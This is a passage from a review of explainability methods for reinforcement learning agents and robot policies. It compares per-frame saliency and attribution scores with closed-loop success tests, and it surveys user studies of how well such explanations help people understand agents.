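
1. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, using a network trained on sequences.
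2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Summarise the full training set, and the training set without each cluster, in the same numerical form.
4. Train a new policy without each cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
5. In the state of interest, find the new policies whose actions differ most from the original's. If several are tied, choose the one whose training set changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster it lacked.

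The experiments covered a small grid world with 60 trajectories, Seaquest with 717, and a simulated running robot with 1,000. The clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen. The method required 28 additional policies, one for each cluster.

Removing a cluster and retraining is a real intervention, so the method does not depend on a critic's estimates. But it explains how the agent came to prefer an action, not whether that action decided the current episode. Its results are also uncertain, because Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) could only partly confirm its claims when they tried to reproduce the study in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*.

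Long trajectories are often too coarse a unit for explaining a decision. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest recordings into pieces of 30 steps and the robot's into pieces of 25, so that each would contain one skill. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) also object to attributing decisions to long trajectories, because one trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. Their method divides recordings into segments of meaningful behaviour, then attributes the agent's actions to those segments.

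Clips from an agent's own runs cannot show how it behaves in situations those runs never reach. To show such situations, Frost and colleagues pause the agent at a random point and let a second, exploratory policy move it somewhere unusual. The original policy then takes over again, and the user watches what it does. Frost and colleagues call these runs counterfactual trajectories. Because the exploratory policy uses only valid actions, the agent can reach every state shown, which is not guaranteed when a programmer places it in a state directly.

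The method was tested in a grid of four connected rooms. In one task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. The counterfactual trajectories showed the agent in the room where users had to predict its behaviour, but the random and low-entropy clips never did. Users' predictions improved in one of two tasks. The exploratory policy was hand-written for this simple grid, and a more complex environment would need a learned one. The method also cannot prepare users for a general change in how the environment responds to actions, such as ice on every road.

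Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole trajectories by average importance. They multiply the Q-value gap from HIGHLIGHTS by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. The version that worked best was

I(s) = [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × |V(s)/V(s_final)|

where s_final is the goal state. From trajectories collected throughout training in Lunar Lander, the five highest-ranked had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The five with the largest average Q-value gap scored 117 and all ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed arm, the difference was only 68.8 steps against 70.0.

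This shows that the ranking favours successful runs, but anyone with the recordings could find those by sorting them by reward. Averaging importance over a run is also a poor way to find a decisive moment. If one step in a run of 100 has an importance of 10 and the others have none, the average is 0.1, so the run ranks below one in which every step has an importance of 0.2.

The second half of the method is more informative. At each state of the chosen trajectory, Clifford and colleagues force a different action and then let the policy continue. In Acrobot, every such deviation from the trajectory chosen by their measure led to a longer run, while some deviations from the one chosen by the Q-value gap alone led to a shorter run. This is expected, since the method deliberately selects one of the best runs in the collection, and most changes make it worse. But the deviations measure the effect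 of a different action, which the Q-value gap only estimates. Comparing their results step by step would show where a different action worsens the outcome most. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking for such critical states in future work, because their ranking of trajectories is less useful for fully trained agents, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

### When, but not which part of the input

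Most of these methods identify when something important happened, but not which part of the input mattered at that moment. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, EDGE, on You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner often lost to a blocker that had learned to throw it off balance by deliberately falling over. EDGE highlighted the steps in which the blocker did this, but not which input the runner was reacting to. After looking at those steps, the researchers guessed that it was the sight of the blocker, so they hid the blocker from the runner at those moments. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 when other methods chose the steps.

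Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to cover both time and image regions by extending saliency maps over a sequence. They used Atari agents that receive the last four frames at each step and also have a memory. A separate network learns a mask that hides as much of these frames as possible while keeping the agent's actions and value estimates the same. Its training loss adds up the errors over a whole episode:

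Σₜ γᵗ [L(π(masked sₜ), π(sₜ)) + α |v(masked sₜ) − v(sₜ)|] − β × (amount hidden)

L is the distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the mask, and α and β weight the other two terms. Shi and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps. In the driving game Enduro, the masks kept other cars visible in several frames at once. The same car was usually less salient in older frames.

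To compare their maps with those from other methods, they trained new policies that received only the highlighted pixels. In Enduro, these policies scored 2,903 with the new method's maps, 2,369 with SARFA's, 1,741 with those of Greydanus and colleagues, and 819 with gradient maps. These scores show that the highlighted pixels contain enough information to play well, but not that the original agent used them.

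A second test ran the original agent on masked frames. The agent scored at least as well as before, and its behaviour stayed closer to its original behaviour than with masks trained one step at a time. However, those masks also preserved the agent's score, and the comparison covered only seven episodes per method.

Shi and colleagues then hid parts of the four frames without changing the agent. Hiding information in any one of the three older frames had little effect on the score, while hiding it in the newest did more harm. When they hid information in the newest three frames, or in all four, the agent almost completely failed. Testing one older frame at a time would therefore not have shown how much the agent relies on combining frames.

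Adding up a mask's errors over an episode does not by itself explain the episode's result. For an agent without memory, each frame contributes a separate error to the sum, with earlier frames weighted more. The training states also come from the unmasked agent, so they leave out states that the agent would reach only with masking. The masks can show that a car two frames ago affected the current steering, but not that the agent lost the race at a bend 200 frames earlier.

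## Do per-frame rankings match what matters when the policy keeps running?

For the car on two roads, an input's per-frame score did not match its effect on a run. Researchers can test how often this happens in trained policies by masking the inputs that a method ranks highest, running the policy again in closed loop, and recording whether it still succeeds.

Most tests of faithfulness stop after one decision. Huber and colleagues scored saliency maps by the agent's output for single frames, and *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) runs its deletion and insertion tests on one state at a time. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), which studies agents that follow written directions through simulated spaces, masks the regions its maps highlight and measures how much less likely the chosen action becomes. It then subtracts the average effect of random masks, a sensible control for the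 disturbance any mask causes. But the score does not measure whether the agent would still have reached its destination.

Two studies from 2026 compare single-step scores with the results of whole runs. Both use simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements.

### Masking one input during one phase

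Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, asked which inputs an arm needs and at what point in a task it needs them. Their policy, OpenVLA-OFT, has four inputs: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the arm's sensed position and the instruction. They used 30 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. For each task, their method works as follows:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly.
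2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block, so that five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks.
3. Choose some blocks to keep. Replace the others with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction.
4. Run the policy again from the same start. The cameras record the scene as it now is, so the effects of each replacement carry forward.
5. Record success or failure, repeat with many other choices of blocks, and compute each block's Shapley value, with the probability of success as the payoff.

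To find the phases, the method looks for the step at which the average movement before and after differs most:

C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · |mean before − mean after|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps on either side of the boundary, and movements are measured in standard deviations. If the average shifts by 2 after 16 of 40 steps, C is √9.6 × 2, or about 6.2, which exceeds the threshold of 5. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight actions at a time, so the method then moves the boundary to the nearest step at which the policy receives a new observation. The boundaries stay at the same steps in every re-run, so an arm slowed down by a missing input may still be reaching for the bowl at the start of the phase in which it originally lifted it.

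The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. For instance, in the tasks that test whether the robot pursues the right goal, the instruction contributed most in the early phases, while the wrist camera and the arm's position mattered more later.

Kim and Park then compared several ways of ranking the blocks. In their deletion test, they replaced the top one to five blocks and measured the loss of success. In their insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. Higher scores are better in both, unlike in the deletion test for classifiers.

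| Ranking based on | Re-runs the policy? | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for success | Yes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one block is replaced | Yes | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | No | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | No | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The per-frame score here is the immediate change in the action. In the deletion test, it achieved about three-quarters of the Shapley ranking's advantage over a random order, so it is good at finding inputs whose loss ruins a run. In the insertion test, it achieved only a quarter. All the insertion scores are low because an arm with at most five blocks of information rarely finishes its task, and Kim and Park treat these scores only as a relative ranking. In both tests, the confidence interval for the difference between the Shapley ranking and the per-frame score excluded zero.

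Re-running the policy does not by itself guarantee a better ranking. The ranking that replaces one block at a time also uses whole runs, but its insertion score is lower than the per-frame ranking's, although the two confidence intervals overlap. Redundant inputs probably explain the lower score. For example, if an arm can grasp a bowl using either camera alone, replacing one camera's images does no harm. Both cameras therefore score zero and rank last, so an arm that keeps only the top-ranked inputs has neither. Shapley values give each camera half the credit for the grasp.

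The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley ranking, because Kim and Park computed it from the same quantity that the tests measure, using the same replacements. They did not test LIME or Grad-CAM. Masking methods such as LIME compute their explanations from per-frame scores like the one Kim and Park used, so the result applies more directly to those methods than to Grad-CAM.

### Success by another path

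Masking an input can push the arm off its original path without making it fail. Kim and Park distinguish two kinds of recovery. In behavioural recovery, a later input brings the arm back towards the path of the successful run. In functional recovery, a later input raises the chance of success after an earlier input is lost, and raises it more than it would if nothing were missing.

Kim and Park looked for both functional and behavioural recovery in pairs of blocks from different phases. In pairs that seemed redundant, where the later input contributed more if the earlier one was missing, functional recovery occurred in 81.3% of cases, compared with 18.8% for control pairs. They acknowledge that the rate is high partly because they selected the pairs for a closely related property. Functional recovery without behavioural recovery, which occurred in 62.5% of cases, is more informative. In such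 pairs, the arm's average distance from its original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 cm during the run. Some of that distance may reflect delay, since the method compares positions at the same time step.

Behavioural recovery, a return to the old path, occurred in half of the control pairs, so it is poor evidence that a later input made up for the loss. A method that judged these runs by how closely they matched the original actions or positions would count many successes as failures.

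Across all 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, replacing the earlier block raised the later block's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. These later inputs act as backups, like the position input of the car whose wind sensor fails. Per-frame scores from an undisturbed run will tend to underrate them too.

### Two tests of the same heat maps

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) tested heat maps of camera images instead of whole inputs. The policy, Evo-1, starts from random numbers and refines them in 32 steps into a sequence of 50 movements. It carries out the first 14 or 15, then takes new images and plans again. The layers that produce the movements use attention, which assigns a weight to each patch of the image. The GRAF-VLA method multiplies these weights by their gradients, somewhat as Grad-CAM weights feature maps, and combines the results over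 layers and refinement steps. The baseline, adapted from the AGVP method, averages the attention weights without gradients and has two variants, one using only the early layers and one using all of them.

Agrawal and colleagues evaluated both per-frame explanation methods in two ways. In the action-distance test, the robot always acts on the full images. Each time it takes new images, the policy also plans from a masked copy, and the test measures the distance between the two planned sequences of movements. In the full-run test, the robot carries out the plan made from the masked images. At each new observation, the method computes a new map and masks the patches that now rank highest, until the task succeeds or time runs out.

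On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks such as closing a tap, the two tests favoured different methods. Masking the top 20% of patches changed the planned movements slightly more with the baseline's maps (15.12) than with GRAF-VLA's (14.75), and the baseline stayed ahead at 40%, 60% and 80%. But in full runs, masking GRAF-VLA's top patches reduced success far more than masking the baseline's. The table gives success rates in per cent. A good map should produce low rates when its top patches are masked and high rates when only they are kept.

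| Benchmark and patches | Random | Baseline, early layers | Baseline, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% masked | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, top 30% masked | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% masked | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, top 30% masked | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
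| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

The paper does not say which variant of the baseline its action-distance results describe. This matters little for the reversal, because GRAF-VLA did better than both variants in the full runs with 10% to 70% of patches masked. Each Meta-World figure covers 500 runs, so the differences of 17 and 25 points at 10% masking are unlikely to be due to chance.

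A more serious concern is that Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA's settings for success in full runs, though with different random seeds, but left the baseline at its published settings. The comparison may therefore exaggerate GRAF-VLA's advantage as a method. It still shows that the two tests can rank the same maps in opposite orders, and that someone with only the action distances would have picked the worse map.

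A plausible reason is that the distance weights all changes in movement equally. A large detour on the way to a tap may do no harm because the policy corrects it after the next observation, while a small error as the gripper closes can lose the object.

On LIBERO, the tests largely agreed. Masking 20% of the patches by the baseline's ranking changed the planned movements more than masking by GRAF-VLA's (3.93 against 3.50), and the baseline's early-layer variant also did more damage in full runs at 10% and 30%. The tests disagreed mainly when most of the image remained. With the top 70% of patches kept, the success rate was 86.0% using GRAF-VLA's maps and 80.8% using the early-layer baseline's, although the action distances slightly favoured the baseline at 80%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the LIBERO robot's two cameras let it make up for patches missing from one view, which would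 make the exact ranking less important.

The full runs also show that a per-frame map can identify much of what a run depends on. Masking a tenth of the image by GRAF-VLA's ranking reduced success on Meta-World to 18.8%, whereas masking a random tenth left it at 65.8%. But the all-layer baseline did worse than random patches when only 30% or 50% of the image remained, and the action-distance results did not reveal this failure.

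### Hiding objects, grippers and backgrounds

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, hid recognisable parts of the scene throughout a run. They replaced each part with a background colour, plain black or a coarse mosaic, and measured success on four sets of LIBERO tasks. These are some of the average losses, in percentage points:

| Part hidden | Replacement | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
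|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | Background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target object | Black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper | Black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot | Black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Background | Black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background | Mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

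As expected, the target object matters to all three policies, but even similar policies can differ in how much they depend on seeing the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Hiding the gripper barely reduces OpenVLA-OFT's success but eliminates most of OpenVLA's.

The losses also depend on what replaces the hidden region. π0.5 loses 52.9 points when the gripper is painted in the background colour but only 6.7 when it is painted black, probably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is. Blacking out the background leads to a loss of 25.3 points, so the gripper ranks above or below the background depending on how the experimenter hides the gripper. Picard and colleagues found the same weakness in deletion tests of classifiers, and re-running the policy does not remove it.

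Shi, Ren and colleagues also recorded where the policies' attention fell. The patch with the highest attention weight was on the robot or a task object in 96% of cases for OpenVLA and 63% for π0.5. Those regions matter in full runs, so attention and masking broadly agree. However, they did not rank patches by attention and mask them in that order, so their results do not test the ranking itself.

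### Large changes that do not matter and small ones that do

A change in the predicted action may not change the outcome. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a robot's instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. Action predictions read from the network's intermediate layers shifted in all four policies tested, so the instruction had some influence. Yet the arm still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, depending on the policy. Two of the policies did the same on real robots, in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. A score based on the change in predictions would give the instruction some importance but would not show that it rarely determined which object the arm picked up.

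The instruction's importance also varied with the task. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's object tasks, but from 98.0% to 11.7% on its goal tasks. The goal tasks share a scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

Small changes can also ruin a run. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) replaced the activations in OpenVLA, one layer at a time, with reconstructions built from a limited number of features. The reconstructions were accurate, but success in full runs was near zero for three of the four layers tested and 34.8% for the fourth. The paper suggests that small errors shifted the policy's movements and then built up. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. Because the scene wasn't changing, the policy kept receiving the same image and outputting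 almost no movement.

### How far the evidence goes

Per-frame scores are much better than chance at finding what a run depends on, but they can rank inputs in the wrong order, and a test of single steps alone may not reveal the mistake. The evidence for this comes from few policies. The direct comparisons cover only OpenVLA-OFT and Evo-1, both in simulation, and Kim and Park derived their phases from one successful run per task. Jiang and colleagues used real robots, but they tested changed instructions rather than rankings of inputs.

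Masking is another source of doubt, because no robot trained with an average image in place of its camera view. Kim and Park repeated their analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images instead. Rankings from different replacements correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. The method therefore identifies the most important blocks fairly reliably, though the sizes of their scores are not reliable. Judging by the gripper, the choice of replacement seems to matter more when only part of an image is hidden.

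Measuring whole runs also takes a lot of computation. With 20 blocks, Kim and Park's method needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for one task and one type of replacement, while GRAF-VLA computes a map in a single backward pass. Trying every combination would take about a million runs. Sampling works reasonably well, since 128 random orders gave rankings with a correlation above 0.89 with the true ones in a simulated game with known Shapley values. Computation also limited Beechey and Şimşek, who could calculate exact values for the agent's behaviour in one version of Mastermind but not for its outcomes.

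### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The robot policies in these comparisons learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has trained on the consequences of its own mistakes, so it may recover more often when an input is missing. That could make per-frame rankings more or less accurate. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for such policies, although several studies come close.

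Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to drive a simulated car along a lane, then trained a masking network like the one in their 2021 work on Atari agents, but for single frames. On nine of ten road maps, the unchanged policy earned a higher average return with masked images than with full ones. The visible pixels were enough for whole runs, and the hidden ones may have been a distraction. But they didn't run this test with random masks or masks from other methods. When they compared methods, they used newly trained policies instead of the original one, as in their 2021 work.

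The researchers also checked whether a mask's quality on single frames predicts the return. They made several masks for the same car and measured, on ten frames, how much of the lane markings each mask kept and how much background it removed. Keeping the markings accounted for 27% to 55% of the variation in return on four road maps, and a score that combined both measures accounted for 56% to 81%. These results are encouraging for per-frame explanations, but the researchers had to decide beforehand that the masks should keep the lane markings. On unfamiliar roads, the masks drifted from the markings to grass and water over successive frames until the car got stuck, a failure that frames from the training road would not have shown.

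Other studies measure how inputs affect whole runs but don't test a per-frame ranking against those effects. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed three kinds of information from agents that defend a computer network. One agent's average reward fell drastically, to −781, when it could no longer track which machines the attacker had entered. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) also re-runs its agents, but it disturbs their actions at critical time steps, so it ranks moments instead of inputs.

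*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses both kinds of score for policies that choose sepsis treatments. The first score measures how much the probability of survival, calculated with a model of how patients respond, changes when an input such as a patient measurement is disconnected from the network. The second measures how often the chosen treatment changes when the input's values are shuffled among patients. The paper presents the scores as complementary. An input can rank high on the second and low on the first if the treatments it switches between work equally well. Beechey and colleagues found the same for the road sign at a junction where both roads lead to the destination.

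## Which explanations help people understand an agent?

An explanation can match what drives an agent without helping anyone understand the agent, so researchers also need to test explanations on people, which they seldom do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study. Existing studies use different tasks, such as describing an agent's strategy, predicting its next action or choosing the better of two agents, and an explanation can help with one task but not another.

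### Describing what the agent is trying to do

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. In each of 14 situations, the agent had to attack one of four areas. One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars (which show how much of each type of reward the agent expects from each action), or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

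People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. This is partly because the tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score.

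*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined saliency maps with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which show clips of an agent's most important moments. The researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people five clips of each. The clips showed either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, with or without saliency maps. Participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They clearly scored better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, but adding saliency maps made no significant difference. Without maps, the average score was 2.5 for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 1.5 for random ones. With maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73.

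The maps may have helped slightly more in a second part of the task, where people described each strategy in words. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The maps mainly helped people notice that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps did not help more. The maps were hard to follow in a moving video, and fewer than a third of people's justifications mentioned them. Some people in pilot studies thought an agent with widely spread attention was considering more information, when it had not learned what was important. The scoring was also based on the objects each agent was rewarded for, but a network need not attend directly to those objects. A faithful map could therefore lead people to the wrong answer.

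Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a similar experiment with reward bars instead of saliency maps. They asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right. After screening, 127 people judged agents in a highway simulation and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips did better than random clips only in Pac-Man, and combining them with reward bars was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments.

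The bars had an advantage in this test because they nearly show the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Pac-Man, the researchers also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars show.

Towers and colleagues set a harder task. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Given one game situation and an explanation, 100 people had to name the agent's goal. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, then rated that type from 1 to 5:

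| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing among the four goals would be right 25% of the time. The two explanations that describe the future did best, but showing expected rewards helped mainly with one goal. People identified the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one that expected negative rewards, 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, people who saw expected rewards did little better than guessing. With SARFA's maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

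In Puri and colleagues' experiment, SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve more puzzles. The two results are compatible, since a map can highlight the pieces behind one good move without showing the agent's goal over a whole game. The reason the videos did so well is less clear. No group watched ordinary clips of the agents, so the advantage may come from seeing an agent play at all rather than from seeing it play in a similar situation.

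### Predicting the next action

Anderson and colleagues also asked people to predict each of the agent's 14 attacks. People saw the explanation only after making their prediction, so it could help them only in later situations. No group improved over time, and the best group varied by situation. In three situations, people with no explanation were the most accurate and people with both maps and bars were the least accurate.

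The group with both explanations thus described the agent well but could not reliably predict its actions. Some people in this group tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations succeeded with simple rules, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

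This agrees with Iyer and colleagues, who found that saliency maps were about as useful as plain screenshots for predicting Ms. Pac-Man's moves. The closed loop is not the only reason for such results. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that saliency maps taught people about some features an image classifier was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

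Predicting one action is also a limited test of understanding. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers point out that the answer is easy to check but may be easy to guess, and that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal. Someone who correctly predicts that a car will steer left may still not know whether it will stay on the road.

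### Choosing an agent and spotting a flaw

People in Huber and colleagues' study also chose which of two agents should play for them, and earned a bonus if they chose the one that scored more. Without saliency maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips averaged 2.1 correct choices out of 3, compared with 1.63 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014). Adding maps to the random clips raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), but adding them to HIGHLIGHTS clips made almost no difference.

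Maps may be more useful to people who know how such agents work. Among participants with experience in AI, those who saw maps made 2.25 to 2.5 correct choices on average, compared with 1.6 for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. However, each of these groups had only four or five people, so another study would be needed to establish that the maps helped.

The type of explanation also affects which flaws people notice. In the survey of 31 students by Greydanus and colleagues, saliency maps revealed that an agent relied on hint pixels. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent falsely expected large penalties for attacking its own side. This expectation was left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random. After training, it attacked its own side only when it had no alternative. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

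### Explanations that people like

In Towers and colleagues' study, people rated the description of the next action almost as highly for understanding as the videos, but their answers were right less often with the description, by 24 percentage points. When they were very confident in an answer with the description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated expected rewards lowest, but their accuracy with them was the second highest. Septon and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the highway simulation, where reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction.

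A comparison with LIME shows how easily such results can be overstated. In *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 28 people played a taxi driver who receives advice from an AI on where to go next. Each person played 12 steps with LIME's explanations, shown as five saliency maps, and 12 with ADESSE's. ADESSE shows a single map of taxi demand relative to supply, with arrows for the action the policy would advise in each square, and lists the inputs that most affected the demand forecast.

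ADESSE received higher ratings on all seven satisfaction questions, and people using it chose their actions in 27% less time. They also earned more reward on average (98.2 versus 90.2), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the paper's abstract lists it among the findings. Nobody played with the advice alone, so the results don't show whether either explanation method improved on it. Five maps per decision may have been too many to read.

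Ratings cannot replace a test of understanding, though ratings and accuracy sometimes improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more questions correctly with the explanations they rated more highly. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave an average rating of 4.00 to the claim that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. That rating measures how predictable the agents seemed to them, and people in Towers and colleagues' study were often wrong about how well they had understood.

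### Helpful explanations can be unfaithful

Correct answers about an agent do not prove that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can teach people something true about the agent's strategy while being wrong about the decision it is supposed to explain. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) redraws a game frame to make the agent choose a different action. People saw the original frame and the new one, each labeled with the agent's supposed action, and the images helped them work out which objects mattered to three Pac-Man agents. But when the researchers gave such images to the agents, the agents chose the intended action for only 46% to 59% of them.

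Septon and colleagues' reward bars may be faithful to the agents' choices and still poorly predict the rewards that follow. The agents learned with HRA, whose separate estimates Juozapaitis and colleagues had found unreliable. Septon and colleagues asked participants only about the agents' priorities, so their study could not detect such errors.

People are also poor at noticing unfaithful explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with a model's help. Those who saw good saliency maps rated them 5.37 out of 7, and those who saw random ones rated them 4.71. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust in the model's predictions. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasive explanations, so it measures faithfulness separately, without human judges.

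### Foreseeing behaviour in new conditions

Most of these studies ask about situations like those in the explanations. Frost and colleagues instead asked what their agent would do from an unfamiliar room, where it usually failed. For each question, people chose among three videos, only one of which showed the real agent. With ten people in each group, the results were:

- 36.4% correct after counterfactual trajectories, in which the agent is first moved to unusual places;
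- 14.6% after clips of states where the policy strongly preferred one action;
- 4.0% after random clips.

Guessing would give 33.3%, so the counterfactual trajectories did not let people recognise the agent's behaviour, but only prevented the mistake that the other clips encouraged. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, and the clips from the familiar room gave them no reason to doubt this. In a second task, 57 other responses about whether the agent would succeed from a given room were 63% to 69% accurate, with no significant difference between the groups.

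People may understand a policy better when they are taught it than when they are only shown it. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people the policies of two simulated robots and tested how well they could predict the robots' behaviour in new layouts. Correcting examples of wrong behaviour and putting their reasoning into words helped people remember the policies over time. The people who predicted best inferred a robot's rewards from its moves. Knowing an agent's rewards may be more useful in a new layout than knowing the reasons for single actions, but Narayan did not compare the two.

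A robot's estimated success rate may be more useful than an explanation for predicting whether it will succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), estimated success rates were the most useful information for this purpose, though many people also wanted to know how the robot fails. Studies of explanations often withhold such figures. Huber and colleagues, for example, covered the game's score so that people would have to judge the agents by their play. This is a sensible way to compare explanations with each other, but it doesn't show whether they help people who already know how often the agent succeeds.
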